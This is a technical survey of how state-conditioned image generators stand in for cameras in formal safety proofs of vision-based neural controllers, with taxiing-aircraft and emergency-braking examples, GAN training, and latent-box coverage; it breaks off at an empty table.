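# State-conditioned image generators in closed-loop safety proofs

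## Why a closed-loop proof needs a model of the camera

A state-conditioned image generator is a neural network that takes the physical state of a vehicle, such as its position and heading, and produces an image like the one the vehicle's camera would record there. Researchers use such generators in safety proofs for vehicles that a second neural network steers or brakes using camera images. Simulations and road tests can show that a vehicle behaved well in the cases tested, but a proof has to cover every case within a stated range. It therefore needs a mathematical description of everything that happens between the vehicle's position now and its position a moment later. Engineers have usable equations for the motion of aircraft and cars, and a trained neural network is a fully known function, but they have no such description of how the camera produces an image from the vehicle's state.

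### The loop and its reachable sets

Write $s$ for the state, the few physical quantities that the equations of motion track, and $e$ for the surroundings: light, weather, road markings and whatever else affects the picture. The camera $P$ turns state and surroundings into an image. The controller $C$ turns the image into an action, and $C$ here includes any network that first estimates the state from the image. The dynamics $f$ then turn the old state and the action into the next state:

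$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,\; C(P(s_t, e_t)))$$

In a closed loop, each action changes the state and therefore the next image. A small misreading at one step can put the vehicle somewhere that makes the next misreading worse, or its effect can fade. Accuracy on single images is not enough to determine which will happen.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) defines the reachable set at step $k$ as every state the loop can be in after $k$ steps, from any allowed starting state and under any allowed sequence of surroundings. A safety property specifies an unsafe region, such as everything beyond the runway's edge, and the vehicle is safe up to step $k$ if no reachable set up to that step touches the region. Some properties also require progress, such as the one in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*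 (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), which requires every run to enter a goal region.

Cai and colleagues' definition lets the surroundings change freely at each step, so the sun can be low at one step and high a twentieth of a second later. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, hold the surroundings fixed for a whole run. Cai and colleagues' definition includes every run that the fixed one allows, so a proof under it covers both, but the proof must also rule out crashes along sequences of images that no real vehicle would meet.

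Verification tools can't compute the exact reachable set for most systems of this kind, so they compute an over-approximation, a larger set guaranteed to contain the true one. If the larger set misses the unsafe region, the true set does too. If the larger set touches the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive, because the true set may still miss it. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) divide the state space into small boxes called cells and label each one either guaranteed safe or inconclusive. A simulated run from an inconclusive cell into the unsafe region would show that the cell is not safe. Without such a run or a safety proof, the cell stays unresolved.

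### What a network verifier does

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a box, meaning a lowest and a highest value for each input to the network, and computes a range that contains the network's output for every point in the box. It does this without trying points one by one.

A toy network with one input $x$ between −1 and 2 illustrates the method. It computes $h = \max(0, x)$, a very common nonlinear step called a ReLU, and outputs $2h - x$, which ranges from 0 to 2. Adding the range of $2h$ (0 to 4) to the range of $-x$ (−2 to 1) gives bounds of −2 and 5, which are correct but very loose because this calculation ignores that $h$ depends on $x$. A widely used family of verifiers instead bounds each nonlinear step between two straight lines. Here $h$ lies between $x/2$ and $\tfrac{2}{3}(x+1)$ over the whole input range, and substituting those lines gives an output between 0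 and 2, which is exact. On networks with thousands of such steps, the lines give loose bounds, and the verifier can then split the input region into pieces and bound each one separately.

When a controller receives the state directly, a verifier for the controller provides most of what a closed-loop proof needs. It takes a cell of states and returns a range of actions, and the equations of motion turn these into a set of possible next states. Katz and colleagues divide each of the two state variables of a taxiing aircraft into 128 intervals, which makes 16,384 cells, few enough that one query per bound per cell is practical.

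### Why the verifier cannot start from pixels

When the same aircraft is steered by camera, its controller receives an image of 8 by 16 grey pixels, which is small but still gives 128 inputs. Splitting each pixel's range in two would make $2^{128}$ boxes, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Far fewer boxes might be enough, but it is hard to choose them, because the safety property is stated in metres from the centreline and the verifier needs a set of pixel values. Nobody knows how to write down the set of all images of this runway from, for example, two metres left of centre, in any light and with any pattern of wear. The box of all possible pixel values contains that set, but it also contains static and images unrelated to runways, so the controller's range of outputs over the whole box is not useful for proving that it is safe on a runway.

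Hsieh and colleagues point out that a lane is hard to define by pixel intensities, although the requirement that a car stay inside it is fairly obvious.

Much of the work on verifying image networks avoids modelling the camera by starting from one real image and allowing each pixel to change by a small amount. Verifiers can handle the resulting set because it is a box, but it includes speckled images that no camera produces and omits the ordinary view from half a metre further left. Katz and colleagues point out that it also omits changes in lighting and skid marks, which alter many pixels by a lot and in a coordinated way. According to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025), even a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel, so a noise box wide enough to include it would be too loose to prove anything.

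### Proofs without a learned generator

One way to model the camera is to calculate the image from geometry, which is possible for simple scenes. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) do this for an aircraft landing on a runway that consists of two edge lines. Perspective involves dividing by distance, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly because it is piecewise linear. They therefore describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway line fall in the image. In those coordinates, the signs of a few linear expressions determine whether the line crosses the border of a given pixel, and ReLUs can check these signs without error. The camera thus becomes a network with weights set by hand, and an ordinary verifier can treat camera and controller as one function.

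The camera model needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line, or about 35,000 for two lines at Santa Cruz and Shoukry's resolution of 16 by 16. Each of the 4,096 regions in the grid takes 76 seconds on average, and a larger image would quickly increase the computing time. The pixels are black or white and the model has no noise, which they list among its limitations. It also leaves out grass, haze and tyre marks.

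Estornell and colleagues handle 100 by 100 colour images by dividing the scene into known objects. Each object has a mask that marks its pixels and a rule for how it rotates or shifts as the state changes. They bound every pixel of every object by linear functions of that movement, layer the objects back into a full picture, and pass the bounds through the controller and the dynamics. The resulting sets contain the true ones. They tested the method on three standard simulated control tasks (a cart balancing a pole, a pendulum and a two-jointed arm). Bounding the full-size images for the arm took about 26 seconds. The bounds loosen over time. A more serious limitation for vehicles is that the method needs a scene that splits into separate objects with known movements. Estornell and colleagues say that it suits simulators and would need further guarantees before it applied to the real world.

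*Abstract Rendering* (2025) bounds all the images that a camera could record while moving through a continuous range of positions in a Gaussian-splat scene, a three-dimensional model made of many soft-edged blobs. The rendering is ordinary mathematics with rigorous bounds, but the blobs are learned by fitting them to photographs, so the guarantee covers only the fitted scene.

The other main alternative skips images. Many controllers have a perception network that estimates a few numbers from the image, such as distance from the lane centre, and a conventional program that steers by those numbers. Hsieh and colleagues replace the camera and the perception network with a function that maps each true state to a set of possible estimates. They fit the centre of each set by regression on sampled outputs of the real network, and make the set as large as it can be while still keeping the vehicle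 safe. A program checker then confirms that the loop is safe with these sets in it.

Hsieh and colleagues don't prove that the real network's estimates stay inside the sets. Instead, they measure how often this happens on simulated images from a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of corn. Over 90% of the estimates fit under some conditions, but the match is poor in parts of the state space. An estimate outside the sets may err in a harmless direction and not cause a crash, but the proof doesn't cover that moment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), which builds on this work, models perception from sampled runs and treats the surroundings as random draws from an unknown distribution. Its safety guarantee is therefore probabilistic and depends on the vehicle meeting conditions like those in the sample.

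### Putting a generator in the camera's place

Katz and colleagues proposed keeping the controller whole, images and all, and replacing the camera by a generator $g$, a network that they train on images labelled with the state at which the camera recorded them. Its inputs are the state and a few extra numbers $z$, the latent variables, which stand for whatever changes the image while the state stays the same. The loop becomes

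$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,\; C(g(s_t, z_t))), \qquad z_t \in Z$$

where the latent box $Z$ fixes the range of each latent variable. Cai and colleagues call this the surrogate system. The controller still receives an image at every step, but the verifier no longer needs a set of images as its starting point. Chaining $g$ and $C$ gives a single network that runs from state and latent variables to an action, and a box over those inputs is easy to write down. For the taxiing aircraft the inputs fall from 128 to four: two for the state and two latent variables.

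Akinwande and colleagues observe that, once a generator replaces the camera, a controller fed with the exact state is the special case in which the sensor passes the state on unchanged, so the methods developed for such controllers carry over. The generator also makes it possible to state precisely a requirement that nobody could state before. In Cai and colleagues' example, a network must recognise a car five metres ahead in all possible images of one. With a generator, the network must recognise the car in all the images that the generator can produce for a distance of five metres.

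Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that such learned stand-ins have only been tested on samples and come with no formal guarantee, and Estornell and colleagues add that the resulting sets may fail to contain the true ones. Both objections are right, and people who use generators agree that such a proof is about generated images and applies to the real vehicle only as far as those images cover the camera's. It is less clear that this favours the alternatives. The two-line runway is an exact model, but no real runway matches it, and the sets of estimates also rest on samples. A generator can learn worn paint and broken centrelines from data without anyone writing equations for them, but nobody can tell from its weights which real conditions it has missed.

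### Two test problems

Most of the work with generators has used the same two examples, both with images from simulators.

The first is the taxiing aircraft, a Cessna 208B that rolls along a runway at a constant 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. Its state has two parts: the crosstrack position $p$, which is the sideways distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error $\theta$, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway. The flight simulator X-Plane 11 supplies the views, which Katz and colleagues crop, turn grey and shrink to 8 by 16 pixels. The state evolves by

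$$p' = p + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi$$

with speed $v = 5$ m/s, a distance $L$ of 5 m between front and back wheels, and a time step $\Delta t$ of 0.05 s. A perception network estimates position and heading from the image, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle from the estimates:

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$$

The rule only makes sense if both angles are in degrees. At 10 m off centre it gives an angle of −7.4, which in radians would be more than a full turn.

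The controller steers once a second, so each steering angle stays in force for 20 time steps. If the aircraft is 2 m to one side of the centreline, points straight down the runway, and has perfect estimates, the rule gives a steering angle of −1.48°. Since $v/L$ is exactly 1 per second, the heading turns by about 1.5° over the next second, and the aircraft moves only about 6 cm back towards the centre. Misjudging the position by a metre would change the steering angle by 0.74°, half of this correction. The proof has to show that the aircraft never goes past the runway's edge, 10 m from the centreline, and that it ends up near the middle.

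Emergency braking is the other problem, introduced to this line of work by Cai and colleagues. A car approaches a stationary obstacle and has to stop before reaching it. The state consists of the distance $d$, between 0 and 60 m, and the speed $v$, between 0 and 30 m/s. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, in grey or in colour, from the driving simulator CARLA. A perception network estimates the distance from the image, while the speed goes straight to the part of the controller that sets the braking command $u$, a number from 0 to 1. This happens 20 times a second, once per time step of 0.05 s. In the form that Akinwande and colleagues read off from the released model, the dynamics are

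$$d' = d - v\,\Delta t, \qquad v' = v - (2.53 + 5.40\,u)\,\Delta t$$

with deceleration in m/s². Cai and colleagues print the deceleration as $0.009u + 0.0042$, which looks like a far weaker brake. The two versions agree if the printed one measures speed as a fraction of 30 m/s and counts the change per time step, since 0.0042 × 30 / 0.05 is 2.52 and 0.009 × 30 / 0.05 is 5.4.

The car slows at 2.53 m/s² even with the brake off, so from its top speed of 30 m/s it stops within 11.9 seconds whatever the controller does. Akinwande and colleagues follow the loop for that long, which is 238 steps. The property to prove is that the distance to the obstacle never reaches zero while the car is still moving. Full braking slows the car at 7.93 m/s² and stops it from top speed in about 57 m. In just under a third of the range of starting states, the car has too little room to stop and hits the obstacle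 however well its controller reads the images.

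## Which quantities the generator is conditioned on, and how it is trained

The taxiing aircraft and the braking car each have two state variables. The taxiing generator receives both position and heading, while the braking generator of Cai and colleagues receives the distance to the obstacle but not the speed. A quantity belongs in the state if it appears in the equations of motion, and in the generator's input if it changes the camera image.

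### Sorting by two questions

| Quantity | Do the equations of motion need it? | Does one image show it? | Where it enters the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosstrack position and heading (taxiing) | Yes | Yes | Dynamics and generator |
| Distance to the obstacle (braking) | Yes | Yes | Dynamics and generator |
| Speed (braking) | Yes | No | Dynamics and controller |
| Lighting, weather, road texture | No | Yes | Latent variables |

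The dynamics and the generator must use the same values for position and heading. If the generator took position from a latent variable instead of its state input, the proof would have to allow for an aircraft that is on the left of the runway while its camera shows the view from the right. The controller could then steer either way from any state, and the proof would fail.

Speed is different because a parked car 20 m ahead looks the same at 5 m/s as at 25 m/s, apart from some motion blur. The controller still needs to know it. Under full braking the car needs about 1.6 m to stop from 5 m/s and 39 m from 25 m/s. The speed therefore bypasses the image and joins the estimated distance inside the controller, where a small network with layers of 400 and 300 units turns the pair into a braking command. One step of the loop computes

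$$u = C(g(d, z),\; v)$$

This arrangement gives the controller the exact speed, so it assumes a perfect speedometer. A modeller could drop that assumption by adding a small bounded error to $v$, which would require one more input.

Adding speed to the generator's inputs as a precaution might lead an imperfectly trained generator to draw slightly different pictures at different speeds. The controller could then respond to a cue that no real camera provides.

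Whether the images show a quantity also depends on how many of them the controller reads. Two successive frames, for example, show speed. A generator for a controller that reads successive frames would have to produce frames consistent with each other. Cai and colleagues list video generators among the extensions that need more scalable verification.

Lighting and weather change the image but do not appear in the equations of motion, so they belong with the latent variables. Akinwande and colleagues pass the whole state to the camera in their definition of the loop, so the modeller still has to work out which parts of the state affect the image.

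### Distance along the runway

The taxiing aircraft's distance down the runway is harder to classify. It affects the camera image, because the centreline is dashed and the dashes move through the view as the aircraft rolls. It also follows a simple law, increasing by $v\,\Delta t\cos\theta$ in each time step. But it does not appear in the equations for position and heading, or in the safety property.

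Katz and colleagues left the aircraft's position along the runway out of the state and trained the generator with two latent variables meant to capture its effects, such as how much of a centerline dash is visible. As a result, the proof covers runs in which dashes appear and vanish in any order from one image to the next. But the real aircraft rolls about 5 m between steering decisions, so the dashes pass at a nearly fixed rate.

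Treating a predictable quantity as a nuisance variable cannot make the proof miss a crash if the generator can produce every real view for some value of $z$ in the latent box, because the proof then covers every real sequence of images. It may also cover sequences that never happen, which can cause false alarms. But it needs far fewer cells, since adding a third state variable, cut into 128 intervals like the other two, would raise the number from 16,384 to about 2.1 million.

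To turn lighting into a state variable, a modeller would need an equation for how it changes or an assumption that it stays constant during a run.

### Speed in a generator without latent variables

In *Deterministic World Model for Closed-loop Verification of End-to-End Vision-based Controller*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replace the camera with a decoder, a network that maps each state to exactly one image and has no latent variables. Their braking decoder takes both distance and speed, which appears to contradict the sorting above.

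How they handle two other quantities suggests that speed should not be an input to the decoder. In a harder version of the problem, the strength of the brake and the deceleration with the brake off are also uncertain. They keep both out of the decoder because they are not visible to the camera and affect the image only through the distance in later frames. The same is true of speed. Their controller takes a single grey image of 96 by 96 pixels, and when they compare a generated braking image with a real one, they pick the recorded frame with the nearest distance, whatever the speed was.

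Their other test problems differ on whether the decoder receives velocities. For a cart balancing a pole, it receives the cart's position and the pole's angle but neither velocity. For a pendulum, it receives both the angle and the angular velocity. The most likely explanation is convenience, since the pendulum's state has only those two variables.

Conditioning on speed as well as distance probably does little harm. If the real images do not vary with speed and the training states cover all combinations of distance and speed, the decoder fits best by ignoring speed. Any remaining sensitivity to speed would make the set of images slightly too large and could leak a little information to the controller.

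More importantly, their braking controller therefore has no other source for the speed, so on the real car it has to brake by distance alone. Every run in their problem starts between 6 and 6.4 m/s, so a rule based on distance can work fairly well. It would not work in Cai and colleagues' version, where speeds range from 0 to 30 m/s and the stopping distance varies from 0 to 57 m.

### The conditional GAN loss

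Katz and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both train their generators as conditional GANs (generative adversarial networks). This method trains the generator $g$, fed with random values of $z$, against a second network, the discriminator $D$, which receives an image together with a state and outputs the probability that the image is a real one from that state. In its standard form, the objective is

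$$\min_g \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[\log D(x,s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s,z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(g(s,z),s)\big)\big]$$

where the first average runs over real images $x$ with their recorded states. The discriminator raises the total by answering close to 1 for real images and close to 0 for generated ones. The generator affects only the second term, which it lowers by making images that the discriminator takes for real.

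Because the discriminator $D$ also receives the state, it can learn to reject a realistic picture of the runway that doesn't match the state, such as a view from 5 m left of centre paired with a state of 2 m right. No real pair has that mismatch. The generator learns to match the state only through this rejection, and the loss has no term that measures the mismatch in metres.

Katz and colleagues give the discriminator's loss as the average of $\log(1 - D)$ on real images plus the average of $\log D$ on generated ones, and say that the discriminator minimises it. This loss has no minimum, because as $D$ approaches 1 on every image, the first term goes to minus infinity and the second goes to zero. The formula is presumably a mistake, since a discriminator trained that way would be useless.

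The standard loss is meant to make the generator produce each image as often as the real camera does in the same state. For a given state, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_r/(p_r + p_g)$, where $p_r$ and $p_g$ are the probabilities of the image under the real camera and under the generator. Suppose that the real camera shows a dash half the time and a gap half the time, while the generator always draws the gap. The discriminator then outputs 1 for a dash and 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third, for a gap. The generator can lower its loss by drawing some dashes, and it can't lower it any further once it draws them half the time.

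Ideally, the generator reproduces all the images possible at a state, in the right proportions. In practice, it may produce only a few kinds of image that the discriminator classifies as real, a failure known as mode collapse.

The training loss is an average, so a condition that appears in one image in a thousand hardly affects it. The proof covers every $z$ in the latent box, regardless of how often the corresponding image occurs. If the generator never learns the rare condition, training may look successful, but the proof will not cover that condition.

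### Building the taxiing generator

Katz and colleagues started with 10,000 images from the X-Plane simulator, all taken on one runway at Grant County International Airport, between about 300 and 500 m from its start. They drew the states uniformly, with positions from −11 to 11 m and headings from −30° to 30°. Ordinary taxiing would have produced few images of an aircraft 25° off course near the edge of the runway. A proof has to cover those states too, and a simulator can place the aircraft in any of them.

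Each view started as a colour image of 200 by 360 pixels. Katz and colleagues reduced it to the small grey picture that the controller reads, brightened the runway markings, and shifted the pixel values to an average of 0.5. The generator learns to produce these processed images, so it replaces both the camera and the processing. The shift also removes most of the effect of an even brightening of the whole scene, so the generator does not have to represent it.

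Ten thousand images cover the range of states sparsely. The proof divides the same range into 16,384 cells, so there are about 0.6 images per cell, and random sampling would leave about 54% of the cells empty. In effect no state occurs twice, so the discriminator never receives the range of images that are possible at one exact state, and both networks have to infer it from neighbouring states. For example, if the data contain a view with a dash at 2.00 m and a view without one at 2.05 m, the networks have to infer that the 5 cm did not cause the difference.

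Katz and colleagues then built a convolutional generator, a type of network that forms an image by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of numbers with filters that slide across it. The state and the latent variables enter through separate layers:

1. One layer turns the two latent variables, each drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, into a grid of 2 by 1 positions with 16 channels (numbers per position).
2. Another layer turns position and heading into a grid of the same size with 496 channels.
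3. The generator joins the two grids into one with 512 channels, which the convolutional layers enlarge into an image.

The state supplies 97% of the numbers from which the generator builds the image. The latent variables can still affect the geometry, because the next layer can mix all 512 channels. In the discriminator, an extra layer turns the state into an 8 by 16 grid of numbers, which is stacked on the image as a second channel.

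GAN training is often unstable, so Katz and colleagues took several precautions, including spectral normalisation, which limits how much a small change in the discriminator's input can change its output. They made 750 passes through the data in batches of 256 images.

The result was accurate, but the verifiers could not use it. Most required fully connected layers with piecewise linear activations such as ReLUs. Only the generator had to be converted, because the proof does not use the discriminator.

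Katz and colleagues first trained a ReLU network as a new generator against the discriminator they already had. It collapsed and seemed to draw only the gaps between dashes. They then turned to distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a larger one. They sampled states and latent values and trained the ReLU network to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\big\|g_{\text{conv}}(s_i,z_i) - g_{\text{ReLU}}(s_i,z_i)\big\|_1 - \lambda\, D\big(g_{\text{ReLU}}(s_i,z_i),\,s_i\big)\Big)$$

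The first part of the training loss adds up the pixel differences between the two networks' images. The second part, weighted by $\lambda = 0.007$, is lower when the discriminator rates the images as more realistic.

Copying the convolutional generator is an easier task for the student than learning from the real images. The generator can produce an image for any state and latent values, so the student does not run out of training examples, and each pair $(s, z)$ has exactly one correct image. Real images taken at nearly the same state can show a dash in one and a gap in the next, so a network trained to predict them from the state alone would learn a blurred average of the two.

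The final generator has four hidden layers of 256 units, which makes 1,024 ReLUs and roughly 230,000 weights. Katz and colleagues chose this size because it was large enough for realistic images and small enough for their verifier. The generator approximates a convolutional network that itself approximates the X-Plane images, so the proof covers only the image features that both approximations preserve.

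*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses the same method for driving scenes. A convolutional conditional GAN, again with grey images of 8 by 16 pixels, is distilled into a smaller fully connected network. That generator has ten latent variables instead of two.

### The braking generators

Cai and colleagues use the GAN-trained generator in the proof without distilling it, because their verifier can bound convolutional and more complicated layers directly. They built two versions of the generator, each with a controller of matching design. Both versions take the distance and four latent variables as input.

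The simpler version is convolutional and produces greyscale images. One fully connected layer turns the five numbers into a 2 by 2 grid with 128 channels, and four convolutional layers enlarge it. With the printed filter sizes and no padding, the grid would grow from 2 to 6, 14, 30 and finally 32 pixels a side, which is the right image size. The controller uses four convolutional layers to reduce the image to a single estimated distance.

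The other version generates colour images and adds self-attention, which lets each part of the image use information from every other part in one step, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. The generator and controller together have 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers. Each image contains 3,072 numbers, 24 times as many as in the taxiing problem.

In both versions of the braking generator, the distance and the latent variables form one list of five numbers. When a fully connected layer processes this list, each output channel is a weighted sum of the distance and the latent variables. In the taxiing generator, 496 channels start from the state alone and 16 from the latent variables alone. This is equivalent to a fully connected layer with some weights fixed at zero, so the braking generators could learn the same separation, but their design does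 not favour it.

The difference may be small, because the later layers of the taxiing generator can mix the two sources anyway. Neither paper compares the two arrangements, so the choice rests on the designers' judgement. In the braking generators, the distance is one of five inputs, and it has a special role only because the discriminator penalizes images that do not match it.

### Checking that the generator respects its state

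The tester can use the controller's own perception network to check directly whether an image generated for 2 m off centre really looks like 2 m off centre, which the loss does not measure. The tester chooses a set of states, collects real and generated images for each, runs the network on both and compares its estimates.

Katz and colleagues compared real and generated images for the taxiing aircraft by plotting the position and heading estimated from each against the true values. Both sets of estimates followed the true values, with similarly distributed noise. They also simulated taxiing from nine starting positions with each kind of image and obtained similar paths.

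The test has to compare the network's estimates from generated images with its estimates from real ones. Checking only that the network reads the generated images correctly is not enough. If the network misjudges real images by half a metre in some part of the runway, it should misjudge generated images there by the same half metre. If the generated images were cleaner than the camera's, the controller would look better in the proof than it is on the runway.

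Estimates from real and generated images can also match on average but differ at particular states. The estimates from generated images may be biased to the left near one edge of the runway and to the right near the other, and a plot of thousands of points may not show it. Pairing the images one by one is difficult because nobody knows which latent values correspond to a real image's view of the dashes. A tester can instead generate many images at each state with different latent values and check whether the estimate from the real image falls within the spread of their estimates.

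Some differences between estimates matter more than others. The steering rule multiplies the position estimate by 0.74 and the heading estimate by 0.44, so a position estimate that is 0.44 m too high and a heading estimate that is 0.74° too low cancel exactly. Comparing steering angles would therefore be closer to what the proof requires than comparing estimates. Even equal steering errors can have different consequences, depending on where the aircraft is. Katz (2023), in *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, develops a method for designing perception systems based on the unequal effects of perception errors on the closed loop.

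For the braking generators, Cai and colleagues show real and generated images side by side. A reader can compare them by eye, but this doesn't measure the error in the estimated distance. Geng and colleagues point out that an image can be accurate almost everywhere but place an object slightly wrong, and the controller may then choose a very different action.

They respond by including the comparison in training. Besides the difference in pixels, their loss penalises the squared difference between the controller's actions on the generated and real images. This pushes the generator towards accuracy where the controller is sensitive, but it also makes the generator specific to that controller. A retrained controller may rely on other features of the image, so the comparison has to be made again. A low loss on the training images is also weaker evidence than a low loss on images the generator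 has never seen.

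## Latent variables as stand-ins for lighting and other nuisance factors

The latent variables $z$ stand for lighting, the position of the centreline dashes and anything else that changes the image at a fixed state. The latent box $Z$ determines how much of that variation a proof covers.

### The image set at one state

For a single state $s$, the image set contains every picture that the generator draws as $z$ runs over the box:

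$$g(s, Z) = \{\, g(s,z) : z \in Z \,\}$$

The taxiing generator has two latent variables, so the images it can generate at one state form at most a curved two-dimensional sheet in the 128-dimensional space of pixel values. A real image almost never lies exactly on this sheet, so its distance from the sheet is what matters.

The training images determine what the latent variables can represent. Katz and colleagues collected their images in a flight simulator, on one stretch of one runway, and left other weather and times of day to future work. The taxiing generator's latent variables therefore mostly represent where the dashes appear in the image, and no choice of $Z$ will make it generate an image of dusk or rain. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, the ten latent variables are meant to represent lighting, road texture and scenery.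 Its simulated driving images come from several towns and conditions, so the generator at least has examples of such variation to learn from.

### A new value at every step

A proof that a cell $c$ is safe for $T$ steps covers every starting state in the cell and every sequence of latent values. With $U$ for the unsafe region, it establishes

$$\forall s_0 \in c,\;\; \forall (z_0, \dots, z_{T-1}) \in Z^T:\quad s_t \notin U \;\text{ for } t = 0, \dots, T$$

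Each $z_t$ can take any value in the box, regardless of $z_{t-1}$, just as the surroundings can change freely in the definition of the reachable set. If one value of $z$ represents steady sunlight throughout a run, the proof covers that run because the constant sequence $(z, z, \dots, z)$ is in $Z^T$.

The drawback is that the proof also covers unrealistic sequences. Akinwande and colleagues, for example, train a generator on simulated runs. The sun stays at one height between 0° and 90° throughout each run, but their proof allows it to be at any height in that range at every step.

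The effect of letting the latent variables change between steering decisions depends on the control loop. Suppose they can shift the taxiing controller's position estimate by up to half a metre either way, and its estimates are otherwise perfect. By a rough calculation from the steering rule, an aircraft that starts on the centreline with a constant half-metre shift settles half a metre to one side. If the shift can change at every steering decision, the worst sequence of shifts pushes the aircraft less than 1% further out, because this controller barely overshoots when it returns to its line. The heading can swing about twice as far, to 1.3° instead of 0.65°.

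The effect would be larger for a controller that overshoots. If the vehicle overshoots each correction by half, a constant shift of half a metre moves it at most 0.75 m from the line, but a shift that changes sign at every peak makes the swings grow towards 1.5 m. A verifier could then report a danger that would not arise under steady lighting.

A car that overestimates distance brakes late, so the worst sequence of latent values is roughly one that causes an overestimate at every step. A constant nuisance factor could have much the same effect. Choosing the latent freely at each step adds only the possibility of combining the worst lighting at 40 m with the worst lighting at 20 m, when these differ.

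The proof could hold $z$ constant by adding it to the state, but it would then have to divide the latent box into cells too, because a cell of states does not record earlier latent values. Even ten intervals for each of the two taxiing latents would raise the number of cells from 16,384 to about 1.6 million.

Constant lighting need not correspond to a constant latent value $z$. Adversarial training doesn't reward the generator for using the same $z$ for the same conditions at different states. For example, $z = 0.3$ might produce a bright runway at 2 m off centre and a dull one at 3 m. A real run in steady light would then correspond to a changing sequence of latent values, which a proof that held $z$ constant would not cover.

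The assumption in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* allows for this. In the notation used here, with $P$ for the camera and $e$ for the surroundings, it reads

$$\sup_{s,\,e}\; \inf_{z}\; \| P(s,e) - g(s,z) \| \le \varepsilon$$

The proof assumes that for every state and every condition, some $z$ gives an image within $\varepsilon$ of the real one. That $z$ may depend on the state as well as on the surroundings. If the assumption holds and the proof also allows an error of up to $\varepsilon$ in each image, the surrogate's reachable set contains the real system's, because at each step some latent value matches the camera's next image closely enough. This argument works only if the proof lets $z$ change freely between steps, so that freedom is needed for soundness when the latent variables have no fixed meaning.

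### How large to make the box

In their first verification results, Katz and colleagues found that the taxiing generator often produced images with artefacts when its latent variables were near the edges of their training range of −1 to 1, so they narrowed the range of both variables to −0.8 to 0.8. The smaller box keeps 64% of the area (0.8 × 0.8), and 64% of the probability because the training distribution was uniform.

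Such artefacts can determine the result even when they are rare. The verifier returns the lowest and highest steering angle over the box, so one malformed image in a corner of the box can set the range for an entire cell. In a simulation with random latent values, the same image might appear too rarely for anyone to notice.

Cutting the box after seeing the verification results is a bit uncomfortable, since a modeller could make almost any controller look safe by removing the images on which it fails. Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce, and found that the cut did not significantly increase these distances. Presumably the discarded 36% of the box produced mostly malformed images and images that the remaining latent values also produce. But there is no particular reason to choose 0.8 over 0.7 or 0.9, which would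 have kept 49% or 81% of the box. The same cut removes far more when there are more latent variables. In ten dimensions, a box from −0.8 to 0.8 keeps only 11% of the volume.

The braking box is a much more extreme case. Cai and colleagues list a standard normal distribution for the four latent variables of their generators, but in the proof they bound each variable by ±0.01. The density of a standard normal at zero is about 0.399, so the share of the distribution inside the box is

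$$P(|z_i| \le 0.01) \approx 0.02 \times 0.399 \approx 0.008, \qquad 0.008^4 \approx 4 \times 10^{-9}$$

The box therefore holds about 4 in a billion of the images the generator would draw at random for a given distance. Cai and colleagues don't state this share. It is calculated from their figures, and it would be larger if they trained the generator on a narrower range than their table lists. A typical random draw of the four variables lies about 1.9 from the origin, while the box extends at most 0.02 from it.

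This leaves close to one image per distance. The exact spread depends on how sharply the generator responds to $z$, but if a latent variable changes the picture gradually as it goes from −2 to 2, the box spans half a percent of that change. Cai and colleagues use the latent variables to represent the environment, including the weather and the appearance of the car ahead, yet a proof over this box covers almost none of the variation that the generator learned. A cell can count as safe even if the controller would hit the obstacle at $z = (1, 1, 1, 1)$. The random simulations used to find unsafe cells don't catch this, because they sample latent values from the same small box.

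Later work has kept the narrow range. Akinwande and colleagues also use ±0.01 when they verify the released grey generator, so their results for it have the same limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a related benchmark that combines a generator and a distance-estimating network into one network. The report describes the four noise inputs as controlling the environment, and the benchmark also confines them to small ranges.

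The published latent box is probably small because verifying a larger one takes more computation. Cai and colleagues do not divide the box, so each query has to handle all of it at once, and they list wider latent ranges and more latent variables among the extensions that need more scalable verification. A box from −2.5 to 2.5 would hold 95% of the images at one step, but the proof concerns whole runs. If the surroundings drew new latent values from the normal distribution at each of the 238 steps, a box from −4 to 4 would contain about 94% of runs from start to finish. That box is 400 times as wide as the published one in each of four directions.

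The same calculation gives very low coverage for taxiing. The aircraft makes 16 steering decisions in 16 seconds, and only about 0.08% of random latent sequences stay between −0.8 and 0.8 throughout. The real coverage is probably much higher, because values inside the box can produce nearly the same images as many values outside it. Nobody has published a check of this kind for braking.

### Widths relative to the training distribution

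The size of a proof's latent box must be compared with the training distribution to judge how much of the generator's variety the proof includes. A bound of 0.01 has no meaning by itself, because a generator trained on latent values between −0.01 and 0.01 could, in principle, learn to fit every kind of weather into that range by using larger weights in its first layer.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in the GANs they build for comparison with their latent-free decoder in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. Each GAN has two latent variables, and in the main comparison the latent box is exactly the range used in training.

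| Generator | Latent variables | Training distribution | Box in the proof | Share of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
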